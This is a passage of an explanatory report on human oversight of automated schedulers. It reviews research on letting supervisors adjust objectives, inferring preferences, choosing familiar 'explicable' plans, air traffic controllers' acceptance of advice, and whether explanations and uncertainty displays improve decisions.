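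Participants limited to one goal did best when the orders also had one main goal. In the five minutes devoted to searching, they found an average of 7.0 of the ten targets, compared with 5.9 for people who could combine goals and 5.8 for those with the fixed objective. The rest of the time, the participants limited to one goal had to keep switching goals, and four of the ten complained in writing about the restriction.

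All three people who broke the rule against destroying targets were in this group. Clare and colleagues suggest that having to make so many changes led to the violations. That is possible, but three rule-breakers assigned to groups at random would all land in the same group about 9 per cent of the time.

The awareness results are also uncertain. The question-answering scores seem to rest on only two questions per mission. In the mission with changing orders, people with the fixed objective could not stop the planner from proposing forbidden attacks, and cancelling an attack reset its target to "unknown". This may have hurt their reclassification score, though they also did worse in the mission where attacks were allowed.

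Clare counted about 36 statistical tests in the analysis, enough for one or two to look significant by chance. After a strict correction, the interfaces still differed in the number of changes, and ratings of confidence and performance were still higher for free combination than for the fixed objective. No other differences between interfaces remained. But the tests on ratings treated each person's two missions as if they came from different people, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

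The fixed objective also used a different formula from the adjustable ones, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having a choice from the benefit of having better goals to choose from. Its clearest finding is that people felt more confident when they could combine goals, though their results were not clearly better.

### Why a little control can be enough

People may value control even when it changes very little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well American high school students had done on a maths test. Participants could rely on their own predictions or a statistical model's, and their pay depended on accuracy. They knew the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

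In a laboratory experiment with 288 people, 32 per cent of those who could not change the model's predictions chose the model. The share was 76 per cent among those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent among those who could change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount. A fourth group saw the model's predictions and could use them however they liked.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted change:

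| Permitted change to each prediction | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

People were much more willing to use the model when they could change its predictions, even by only two percentiles, which is far less than the model's usual error. Those who chose the model changed its predictions by less than they were allowed to, on average by 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2.

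In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to use the model unchanged, adjust it by up to 10 percentiles or adjust it freely. People who could adjust it were more satisfied, and limiting the adjustments made no detectable difference to their satisfaction. They also rated the model more highly relative to themselves. After learning how large their errors had been, 30 per cent of them chose to use the model unchanged in the next round, compared with 12 per cent of those who could not adjust it.

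The adjustments often made the predictions less accurate. In the first round, people who adjusted freely made larger errors than people who had to accept the model's predictions. Overall accuracy improved in the earlier experiments because more people used the model, and their small changes reduced accuracy less than ignoring it would have.

A similar limit in scheduling might allow any plan that scores within 10 per cent of the best one. This would stop a supervisor from ruining the schedule on a whim, but it would also rule out sending drone A to site 1, which scores 18 against the best plan's 11, even if the supervisor knows about a storm that isn't in the software's data. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help when people have important information that the algorithm lacks.

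Their results also suggest how control could be misused. If small adjustments are enough to win people over, a company could add a slider that never changes the plan, such as one running from 1 to 4 in the two-drone example.

### Setting targets and exploring trade-offs

Some good plans are out of reach however the supervisor sets the weights. Suppose a third drone could get to site 1 in 5 minutes, but launching it would hold up drone A, which would then reach site 2 after 10 minutes. This gives a compromise between the two original plans:

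| Plan | Site 1 reached after | Site 2 reached after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 4 minutes | 14 minutes | $4w + 14$ |
| Compromise | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | $5w + 10$ |
| Scheduler's | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | $6w + 5$ |

The compromise beats the expected plan only if $w$ is below 4, and it beats the scheduler's plan only if $w$ is above 5, so no weight will select it. A supervisor may still want it, for example because site 1 needs a drone within 5 minutes and site 2 within 10.

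All three plans are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change to them can improve one goal without worsening another. The full set of such plans is the Pareto front, which forms the trade-off curve on a graph of two goals. Pareto navigation means moving along the front to see how much a gain on one goal worsens the others.

Ceyhan reviews several ways of searching the front without setting weights directly. In reference-point methods, a person names a desired result for each goal, and the software finds an efficient plan close to it. In NIMBUS, the person looks at a plan and says which results should improve, which should stay the same and which may get worse. NAUTILUS starts from a deliberately poor result and improves it step by step. The person guides the search and sees which further gains would require giving something up.

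People can also rank their goals. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier tool that let users choose and rank the criteria for allocating resources. Users did no better than with a more manual method, but they needed significantly fewer steps. But a strict ranking can produce extreme schedules. If site 1 comes first, the software will delay site 2 by an hour to save a second at site 1.

*ParetoChat* describes software that lets people ask for changes to the objective in ordinary words. A language model turns each request into weights, targets or rankings, and an optimiser uses these to find a plan. At Just Eat Takeaway, the user asked for a balanced plan, then the least delivery delay, then the least travel, and then "a solution between 2 and 3". The software kept a list of all the plans so that the user could return to any of them.

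The language model also misread a request. For another city, the user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay, and the model gave delivery delay 80 per cent of the weight. When the user asked again, it used the same weights and got the same plan. It put delivery delay strictly first only after the user named that method. Ceyhan therefore recommends showing people how the software has interpreted their words.

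Supervisors may also want to see what happens to a plan when something goes wrong. Zajic, Hechtl and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Exploration of Iterative Schedule Modifications*, built a tool for this with the Austrian Federal Railways. An optimiser produces several weekly locomotive plans with different trade-offs, and planners choose one to refine. The plans are made as if every train will run on time, so the planners look for places where two equivalent locomotives are at the same station and could swap the rest of their schedules. If one is running late and the other has time to spare, a swap can stop the delay from spreading.

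The tool ranks the possible swaps but shows planners all the candidates at a station, so they can choose a lower-ranked one for their own reasons. After each swap, it rebuilds the schedule, simulates it many times with random delays based on past records, and reports the average number of knock-on delays. Planners can go back to any earlier version and try something else. Zajic and colleagues report large savings in time and effort, but the railway planners who took part were co-authors of the study, and nobody else tested the tool.

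### Inferring weights from choices and corrections

If people find it hard to state their weights, software can try to infer them. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) describes a common procedure. The software starts with a guess, such as equal weights, and shows the person two solutions. The person picks one or says they have no preference, and the software adjusts the weights and repeats the process. For goals where lower is better, a simple version of the adjustment is

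$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} + \eta \times (\text{result in rejected plan} - \text{result in chosen plan})$$

where $\eta$ sets how much the software changes the weights after each choice.

A supervisor's override can serve as a choice of this kind. Suppose both sites start with a weight of 1, $\eta$ is 0.05, and the supervisor replaces the scheduler's plan with the expected one. Site 1's weight rises to 1 + 0.05 × (6 − 4) = 1.1, and site 2's falls to 1 + 0.05 × (5 − 14) = 0.55. A minute at site 1 now counts twice as much as a minute at site 2, but that isn't enough to change the plan. After the same correction the next day, the weights are 1.2 and 0.1, so a minute at site 1 counts 12 times as much and the software proposes the plan the supervisor wanted.

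But the supervisor may think that site 1 matters only five times as much. The two corrections showed only that the weight was above 4.5. It would be better to ask whether the supervisor would delay site 2 by 7 minutes to reach site 1 a minute sooner. Someone with a weight of 5 would refuse, and someone with a weight of 12 would accept.

People also make inconsistent choices. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) allows for this with a Bradley–Terry model, in which people usually pick the plan that is better by their own weights, but not always. For the two drones, a simple version gives the probability of choosing the expected plan as

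$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2w - 9)}}.$$

This is 50 per cent at a weight of 4.5, 73 per cent at 5 and 95 per cent at 6. The software looks for the weights that make all the person's recorded choices most likely, so it doesn't have to treat each choice as certain. The method was tried on configuring computers and on planning routes that skip some stops.

Neither method identifies why the supervisor made a correction. If the supervisor sent drone A to site 1 because a storm was in drone B's way, the software will give site 1 a higher priority. On the next clear day it will send A there again and waste 7 minutes. If the software asked whether a correction reflects a priority or a fact, the supervisor could answer in a few seconds, which would prevent this error.

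### How changing the weights can mislead

Weights are easy to misread, partly because the effect of each depends on the others. In the second Just Eat Takeaway example, the language model raised the share given to delivery delay from 80 to 90 per cent, a seemingly small change that also halved the share given to travel, from 10 to 5 per cent. A minute of delivery delay then counted 18 times as much as a minute of travel, up from 8 times. The new plan reduced total delivery delay by 3 minutes, from 288 to 285, and added 35 minutes of travel.

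On/off choices have the same problem. In the MIT software, a chosen goal counted 20 times as much as most of the others. If the two-drone scheduler worked this way, a supervisor who thought site 1 mattered three times as much might select only site 1. The scheduler would then give site 1 a weight of 20, well above the switching point, and choose the plan the supervisor expected. But with the supervisor's actual weight of 3, the scheduler's original plan was better, at 23 against 26 (lower is better).

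Even without the sliders, the starting point still influences the supervisor's choice. Ceyhan cites research by Korhonen and Wallenius suggesting that people's final choice may depend on where they start and the order they see the alternatives in. People often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied or tired, or because losses bother them more than gains please them. A supervisor who starts from the scheduler's plan may focus on the 9 minutes lost at site 2, while one who starts from the expected plan may focus on the 2 minutes lost at site 1. Showing both plans side by side from the beginning would reduce this effect.

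Exploring alternatives also takes time. In the MIT experiment, participants limited to one goal changed the objective about every 42 seconds. Clare found that people who made more changes each time they opened the schedule display tended to cover less ground, perhaps because they spent less time watching the map. However, people who made more changes in total tended to cover more. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that people took longer to decide when they had more options to judge in an image colour adjustment task, but not in a text summarisation task.

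Software can reduce the number of plans people look at, but it may miss the best one. Ceyhan tested this by having a language model play the user, with a hidden formula that scored each plan. On problems with three goals and a simple weighted sum as the formula, the simulated user looked at about 6 plans with *ParetoChat* and 18 with either a reference-point method or NIMBUS. It found the best plan in 1 of 30 runs with *ParetoChat*, compared with 7 for the reference-point method and none for NIMBUS. When told to try at least 15 rounds with *ParetoChat*, it looked at about 11 plans and found the best one in 9 runs. Each request took the software 35 to 50 seconds, which is acceptable for a weekly roster but slow for someone supervising drones in flight.

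The hardest problem to notice is a supervisor adjusting the weights until the plan looks familiar. Suppose a supervisor thinks site 1 matters three times as much as site 2, but keeps raising its weight until the software sends drone A there, which happens at 5. The weight no longer matches the supervisor's priorities, and it will affect other decisions. Tomorrow the software may delay site 2 by 4 minutes to reach site 1 one minute sooner, which the supervisor would have rejected. Changing a weight to avoid a storm causes the same problem.

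Such a supervisor also loses a useful check, because a scheduler tuned to agree with them can't reveal their mistakes. Asking supervisors to set the weights before they see the plan makes such tuning harder. If they change a weight afterwards, the software can show what the new value implies, for example that they would now accept up to 5 minutes' delay at site 2 to save a minute at site 1. It can also let them choose whether the change applies only to today's plan.

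## Making automated decisions closer to what people expect

A scheduler can choose a less surprising plan instead of explaining a surprising one. Alibaba did this when its software began to prescribe larger boxes for orders that packers were likely to move to a larger box anyway. Less surprising plans are often less efficient, so designers have to decide how much efficiency to give up.

### Putting a price on surprise

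Researchers call a plan explicable if it is close to the one an observer expects. Such a plan should need no explanation. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues (2016) look for the plan with the lowest sum of cost and distance from the expected plan.

The simplest measure of distance is how much worse the plan looks to the supervisor than the best plan they can see. In the same notation as for model reconciliation, with $M^S$ for the scheduler's model and $M^H$ for the supervisor's, the scheduler minimises

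$$C(\pi, M^S) + a\left[C(\pi, M^H) - C^*(M^H)\right].$$

The penalty rate, $a$, is the number of minutes of real flying time the scheduler will add to make a plan look one minute shorter.

Suppose again that drone B needs 14 minutes to reach site 2, because of a closed area, but the supervisor thinks it needs 5:

| | Real flying time | Flying time the supervisor calculates | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
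| Scheduler's plan (B to site 1) | 11 | 11 | $11 + 2a$ |
| Expected plan (A to site 1) | 18 | 9 | 18 |

The scores are equal when $a$ is 3.5. At any higher rate the scheduler sends A to site 1, as the supervisor expected, and the drones fly for 7 more minutes.

The scheduler still needs its own model. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the supervisor's model can only be a guide, because the plan that looks best in it may be impossible or far too wasteful. If drone B could stay in the air for only 12 minutes, the scheduler should not send it to site 2, whatever the penalty rate.

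A penalty on apparent cost deals only with surprises that come from mistaken beliefs. A supervisor who knows all the flying times may still expect A to go to site 1, just because it is nearest. By the supervisor's own figures, the scheduler's plan is already the best, so it gets no penalty, and the expected plan loses at every value of $a$. To avoid that kind of surprise, the software has to compare the plans themselves. One of the measures Kulkarni and colleagues use is the share of actions that the plans do not have in common:

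$$1 - \frac{\text{number of actions in both plans}}{\text{number of actions in either plan}}$$

The two drone plans have no assignments in common, so their distance is 1, the maximum. If two schedules for 20 tasks differ only by two drones swapping a task, they share 18 of their 22 distinct assignments, and the distance is 0.18.

The penalty can also be steeper. In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020), it grows exponentially with how much worse a plan looks than the best one. A plan that looks 2 minutes worse gets a penalty of about 7, one that looks 5 minutes worse gets about 148, and one that looks impossible gets an infinite penalty. A supervisor's mistaken belief that B could not reach site 1 would therefore rule out the scheduler's plan, however much time it saved.

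Searching for an explicable plan takes longer than searching for any workable one, because an odd last step can spoil a plan that looked sensible until then. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. Their software therefore keeps looking for less surprising plans until it has tried every plan below a cost limit.

### What people thought of explicable plans

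Kulkarni and colleagues tested their method on a simulated self-driving car. Twenty licensed drivers watched it carry out plans and marked whether each action made sense. They also answered questions about how it should drive, and all 20 agreed that it should signal before changing lanes. The researchers used the majority answers to build a model of what drivers expect. They then trained software to predict what share of a plan's actions people would find sensible, based on how far the plan was from the expected one.

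Ten people then judged plans for 13 new problems, and on average they rated the explicable plan above the most efficient one for every problem. In six of the problems, the explicable plan was just as efficient. For example, a car can signal before or after it changes lanes with equal efficiency, so a planner that optimizes only for efficiency could choose either order. In the other seven, the explicable plan was less efficient.

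In a second test, with a delivery robot, the explicable plans always had higher planning costs. The lowest-cost plans put a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, while the explicable ones used separate trips. People again rated the explicable plans higher, but those plans may actually have been better, because a spilled drink could ruin the device. Only the model of people's expectations gave such risky actions a higher cost. If the robot's own costs had included the risk, the lowest-cost plan might have used separate trips too.

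People in the two tests were not asked whether they trusted the car or the robot. The ratings show that the software could predict which actions would look odd. It needs to be able to do this before it can avoid those actions.

### Choosing between a familiar plan and an explanation

A planner can also change the plan a little and explain the rest. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe software that looks for a plan $\pi$ and a set of corrections $E$ to the supervisor's beliefs. The plan must be the best one in the corrected model. Among all such combinations, the software minimises

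$$|E| + \alpha\left[C(\pi, M^S) - C^*(M^S)\right]$$

where $|E|$ is the number of corrections and the bracket is the plan's real extra cost. A high $\alpha$ favours explaining, whereas a high $a$ in the earlier formula favours familiar plans.

For the drones, telling the supervisor about the closed area scores 1, because it takes one correction and wastes no flying time. Using the expected plan without comment scores $7\alpha$. The software therefore explains if $\alpha$ is above 1/7, meaning that mentioning one fact is less trouble than flying for 7 more minutes, which will usually be true. The expected plan becomes more attractive when the better plan would need many corrections, or when communication is difficult, as it is for a rover on Mars.

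Even the plan closest to what people expect sometimes needs an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot in a damaged building whose commander expects it to take a route that rubble has blocked. The robot can clear a different passage and report only the blockage, or it can take its most efficient route, but then it must also tell the commander about two paths that have opened up.

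The 27 people who judged a robot's routes on outdated maps, in the experiment on model reconciliation, saw some routes of each kind:

| Route | Average cost | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Expected | 16 | 0 |

These averages come from different mixes of maps, so the expected route did not necessarily have three times the cost of the best route on the same map. People asked for explanations significantly less often when they saw the expected route. The compromise shortened the explanation, but people asked for one roughly as often as they did for the robot's best route, since both looked worse than the route on their own map.

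Some participants asked for explanations often and others seldom did, with few in between. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning a separate $\alpha$ for each person. They acknowledge that their formula leaves out the effort a person spends understanding an explanation or checking an odd plan.

When a task is repeated every day, it may be easier to change the surroundings. Sreedharan and colleagues imagine a restaurant where customers expect a robot waiter to pass between two tables, but the robot can only go around them. Two barriers would lead customers to expect the route the robot has to take.

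### Showing controllers their own solutions

A European project called MUFASA tested whether air traffic controllers would accept advice that matched their own decisions. Several earlier attempts to introduce software for keeping aircraft apart had failed because controllers were reluctant to use it. Nobody could build software that was certain to solve a problem the way a particular controller would, so the researchers used recordings instead.

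*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment. Sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland first worked by hand through two-minute traffic scenarios, each containing a pair of aircraft that would come too close. Three weeks later, they worked with what they thought was an automated adviser. It suggested a change of heading, speed or both, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion.

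Half the suggestions repeated the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and half repeated a colleague's different solution. All kept the aircraft safely apart. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the exit points, and controllers reported afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
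| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Conformance, the degree to which an automated decision matches what the person would have done, clearly went with acceptance. But controllers rejected 64 of the 256 suggestions that came from their own work. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a project page, gives the number as 61, but 64 fits the other totals in Westin's thesis.)

The gap between the two columns may also exaggerate how much people favour their own methods. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers solve a conflict neatly and the other four clumsily. Twelve will then see their own neat solution and a colleague's clumsy one, while only four will see the reverse. Even controllers with no attachment to their own methods would accept more of their own solutions, because these would be better on average. Westin acknowledges that the layout of the conflicts may have made some solutions better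 than others.

The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0 per cent in quiet ones. Westin suggests that they evaluated the advice less thoroughly under time pressure. If so, a high acceptance rate can reflect haste as well as trust.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, note that people in other fields accept automation less as it gains more authority over decisions. MUFASA found no such effect. Controllers responded in much the same way whether a suggestion left unanswered for 15 seconds expired or took effect automatically. However, the two versions looked identical until then, and controllers seldom took that long to respond.

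### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The controllers might have rejected their own solutions because they were inconsistent, disliked taking advice from a machine, or did not understand its suggestions. In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined these possibilities with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

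To measure consistency, the researchers gave each controller the same conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. Their consistency depended on what counted as the same solution. Eleven controllers mostly or always steered their chosen aircraft to the same side of the other one (seven behind it and four in front), but only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Software that copied a controller's general approach would therefore match that person more reliably than software that copied an exact turn.

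Asking people what they prefer may not show what they do in practice. Seven controllers consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B. In the questionnaire afterwards, nobody said they would do this, and four said they would send B behind A.

The five experienced controllers received advice that supposedly came from another controller in some runs and from automation in others. They accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so the experiment could hardly show whether the source affected acceptance. Some admitted accepting advice they did not agree with. The controllers also rated the "human" advice as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same.

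The nine trainees tried two displays of the headings and speeds that would keep an aircraft safe. They found the more detailed display more cluttered but easier to understand, and accepted advice equally often with either. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Inconsistency is the best supported of the three explanations, though the experiment did not establish that it caused the rejections in MUFASA. Fourteen people, divided between two experiments, were too few to rule out the other two explanations.

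### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later project, MAHALO, used machine learning to produce the advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report experiments with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyse data from 32 of them. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand and, four to six weeks later, received three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own habits, and group advice followed those of all participants together. Optimised advice ignored both and aimed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest possible detour.

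The advice also came with three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only the suggested heading. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest added a written explanation, which stated how far apart the aircraft would be at their closest. Every controller saw all nine combinations for each of two traffic conflicts. Their ratings of agreement gave a different picture each time:

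| Country and conflict | Effect on agreement with the advice |
|---|---|
| Italy, first | Optimised rated above personal and group |
| Italy, second | No overall difference between the three |
| Sweden, first | Personal and optimised rated above group |
| Sweden, second | Personal and group rated above optimised |

One reason for the mixed results is that the optimised advice differed between the countries. In Italy, it came about 20 seconds into the scenario, suggested a turn of around 15 degrees, and aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden, it came after more than a minute and a half and aimed to keep them over 10 nautical miles apart.

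The personal advice was also unreliable. The controllers had solved each conflict only six times, too few to train a model for each person, so the researchers assembled the personal advice themselves from patterns in each controller's solutions. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated this advice as less like their own solution than the optimised advice, and the difference was significant at the lowest level of transparency. They also agreed more with the optimised advice, which fits the idea that people prefer advice that seems like their own.

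Further support comes from a comparison the researchers added after noticing that controllers differed in how far apart they liked to keep aircraft. They split the controllers in each country into two groups, one whose usual distance was close to the optimised advice's target and one whose usual distance was further from it. In the second Italian conflict, with the written explanation, controllers in the closer group typically kept the proposed distance, while those in the other group typically changed it by 2.6 miles. Ten of the 11 significant differences between the groups favoured the closer match. However, seven measures, four conflicts and three levels of transparency make 84 possible comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance.

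Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure, though if anything, more transparency seemed to make responses less favourable. In the second Italian conflict, agreement rose with transparency for group advice but fell for the other two kinds. When controllers could see the target distance, they could more easily tell that they would have chosen a different one. Controllers whose preferences differed from the optimised advice tended to accept it less often and change it more.

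The explanations may still have worked, because a controller who prefers a 9-mile gap and learns that the software is aiming for 7 has a reason to alter the heading. Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, which will sometimes lead them to reject it.

In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) drew up 20 guidelines from the project. They recommend that software look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where feasible, and explain any solution that goes against those preferences. They warn that copying individual controllers could make the whole system less efficient.

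They also conclude that personal advice with little transparency brought the greatest benefits, and that transparency is not needed "as long as the system is doing the right thing". The results are too mixed to support these conclusions, since controllers agreed less with personal than with optimised advice in one of the four cases. Controllers also can't tell whether the system is doing the right thing without some way to check it.

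### What familiar plans cost

Choosing the expected plan may only postpone the surprise. A supervisor who thinks drone B is 5 minutes from site 2 will approve sending it there, and then see it arrive 9 minutes late. The penalty for surprise accounts for how unexpected a plan looks beforehand, but not for how far its results will fall short of the supervisor's expectations. If disappointing results lower trust, as they do in Clare's simulation, the scheduler may lose the trust that the penalty was meant to protect.

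The familiar plan also adds 7 minutes of flight time whenever the situation recurs, or 70 minutes over ten missions. Telling the supervisor about the closed area takes one sentence and helps with every later plan while the area stays closed.

In their 2015 report, Westin and colleagues accept that software built to match people will sometimes reproduce their errors. They propose starting with advice that closely matches each controller's habits, then gradually moving towards better solutions as trust develops. This might help people start using a new tool, which they may otherwise avoid because they haven't used it enough to trust it. But neither MUFASA nor its successors tested this gradual change. Controllers who had accepted a tool because its advice matched their habits might abandon it when the advice began to differ.

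Westin's thesis adds an ethical warning that matching people's habits can raise their trust in a system regardless of how well it performs. A company could use this to win acceptance for a poor scheduler. Even an honest company could mistake early acceptance for evidence that the scheduler is ready for more authority.

Matching individual habits can also cause trouble in teams. Air traffic controllers hand aircraft over to each other, and the next controller has to understand what the last one was doing. A dispatcher who takes over a depot at midday has the same problem if the morning's routes follow a colleague's personal habits.

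People decide inconsistently, so copying their decisions completely is a poor goal. In their MAHALO report, Westin and colleagues suggest a more limited kind of personalisation, in which controllers adjust a few settings, such as the distance between aircraft, and the software optimises the rest. A drone supervisor could similarly set the longest acceptable wait at site 1 and leave the choice of drone to the scheduler.

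Choosing a familiar plan is easiest to justify when it is almost as good as the best alternative. When two plans score the same, the scheduler might as well choose the one the supervisor expects.

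## Whether explanations and displays improve trust and decisions

An explanation can please supervisors, raise their trust and lead them to accept more plans without improving their decisions. Researchers measure these effects in different ways:

| Effect | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of how satisfying or useful it was |
| Reported trust | A questionnaire about the scheduler |
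| Acceptance | The share of all plans that the supervisor accepts |
| Correct acceptance (the "hit rate") | The share of good plans that the supervisor accepts |
| Correct rejection | The share of bad plans that the supervisor rejects |

### How acceptance can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose a scheduler proposes 100 plans for the two drones. Eighty are good, and 20 are bad because the scheduler doesn't know about a storm. As before, rejecting a good plan wastes 7 minutes and accepting a bad one wastes 13. Here is how explanations might change a supervisor's decisions:

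| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Bad plans rejected | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| All plans accepted | 70 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 76 |
| Minutes wasted | 190 | 240 |

A company that tracked only how often supervisors accepted plans would call these explanations a success, although they lead to another 50 minutes of wasted flying time. Counting correct decisions can also mislead. A supervisor who accepted all 100 plans without looking would be right 80 times, more often than in either column, but would waste 260 minutes.

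Two statistics separate the ability to tell good plans from bad ones from a general tendency to say yes. If $H$ is the share of good plans accepted, $F$ is the share of bad plans accepted, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

In the example, sensitivity ($d'$) falls from 1.37 to 0.78, which means the supervisor becomes worse at telling the plans apart. Bias ($c$) moves from −0.16 to −0.64, which means a stronger tendency to accept.

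Calibrated trust is harder to measure. A trust rating at the end of an experiment covers both good and bad plans, so it can't show whether the supervisor trusted the good ones more. Researchers would need a rating for every plan, but they often use correct acceptance and correct rejection instead. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) does this in its review of research on displays for supervisors. These measures show whether people relied on the system at the right times, but not whether trust was the reason.

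### Explaining changes to a nursing roster

The October 2026 study *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* tested explanations on 16 staff at one hospital, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers who draw up rosters. Each person reviewed six suggested roster changes with explanations and six without, in random order. A typical suggestion was to give a nurse a day off, explained by a phrase such as "reduction of overstaffing".

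| Average | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decisions, from 1 to 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Score on a trust questionnaire | 5.35 | 5.32 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the advice | 18.7% | 23.8% |
| Share of viewing time spent on the shift plan | 73.2% | 65.3% |

Only the changes in viewing time, measured with eye-tracking glasses, were statistically significant. In interviews, 11 people said the explanations were useful, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Three people had not noticed the explanations.

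The researchers suspect that people treated the explanations as reassurance and checked the shift plan less. That may be right, but the explanations also gave people more to read next to the advice, which would raise the advice's share of viewing time even if people checked the plan as carefully as before. Average time on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the researchers don't treat that drop as reliable.

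People who found the software easier to understand also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.71. But each person answered both questionnaires in one sitting, so anyone who generally liked the software probably scored it highly on both.

With only 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on acceptance. The paper doesn't report how much each person's score changed between the two versions. If the two scores had a 0.5 correlation, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.8 fewer suggestions accepted to 0.9 more. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but explanations might still change one decision in ten.

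A more serious gap is that the researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted but didn't check whether those suggestions were good. The explanations could have helped people accept more good suggestions and reject just as many additional bad ones, leaving the total unchanged.

### Showing how uncertain a forecast is

The same 16 people also used forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed each forecast as a line, and another added a shaded band for the range of likely values. A wider band meant a less certain forecast.

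Many people misread the bands by looking at how high or low they reached instead of how wide they were. Suppose the band runs from 5 to 7 absences on Monday and from 1 to 6 on Tuesday. Tuesday is harder to predict because its band is wider, but someone making this mistake would say Monday is harder because its band reaches higher.

The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, penalising both missed days and wrongly chosen ones. When the bands were shown, participants averaged 0.94 at finding days when the roster needed changing. They averaged only 0.38 at finding the days with the most certain forecast of patient care, and 0.31 at finding those with the least certain forecast of absences. A note explaining how to read the bands didn't solve the problem.

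Average confidence was 5.00 out of 7 without the bands and 3.94 with them. A fall in confidence can be appropriate if the forecast is doubtful, but people who misread the bands may just have been confused. Confidence was also unrelated to how well people answered the questions common to all versions. A third version added a comparison of last month's forecasts with what had happened, and confidence averaged 4.44. This was not significantly different from either other version, and everyone used the third version last, so practice may have raised their confidence.

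Even people who understood the bands weren't always sure what to do about them. One planner suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. The researchers recommend putting such advice on the display itself, so that a planner sees "consider one extra nurse" next to an uncertain day.

### What the system is doing, why, and what it predicts

Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what a supervisor needs to know about an automated system. It builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people notice what is around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. The model has three levels, which would look like this for the two drones:

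| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing or proposing | Drone B goes to site 1 and drone A to site 2 |
| 2 | Why | A is 9 minutes faster than B at site 2, but only 2 minutes faster at site 1 |
| 3 | What it predicts, and how sure it is | B arrives after 6 minutes and A after 5, but a storm could delay B by 20 minutes |

Chen and colleagues suggested that supervisors in a hurry might need only two of the three, the proposed action and its predicted result. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this.

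In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people supervising several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered a backup. Three of every eight recommendations were wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted.

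Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plans. Another added the reasons for the recommendation, such as the vehicles' speed and how much ground they could cover. The fullest also showed what the software was unsure about, with notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara gives most of the figures in the first two columns below, and the others follow from them:

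| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected | All recommendations accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 63% | 86% |

Participants accepted about the same share of recommendations with every display, but they made far better decisions with the fuller ones. An experimenter who measured only acceptance, as in the nursing study, would have missed this improvement. Response times and workload did not differ between displays. Participants trusted the recommendations more with the fullest display than with the simplest.

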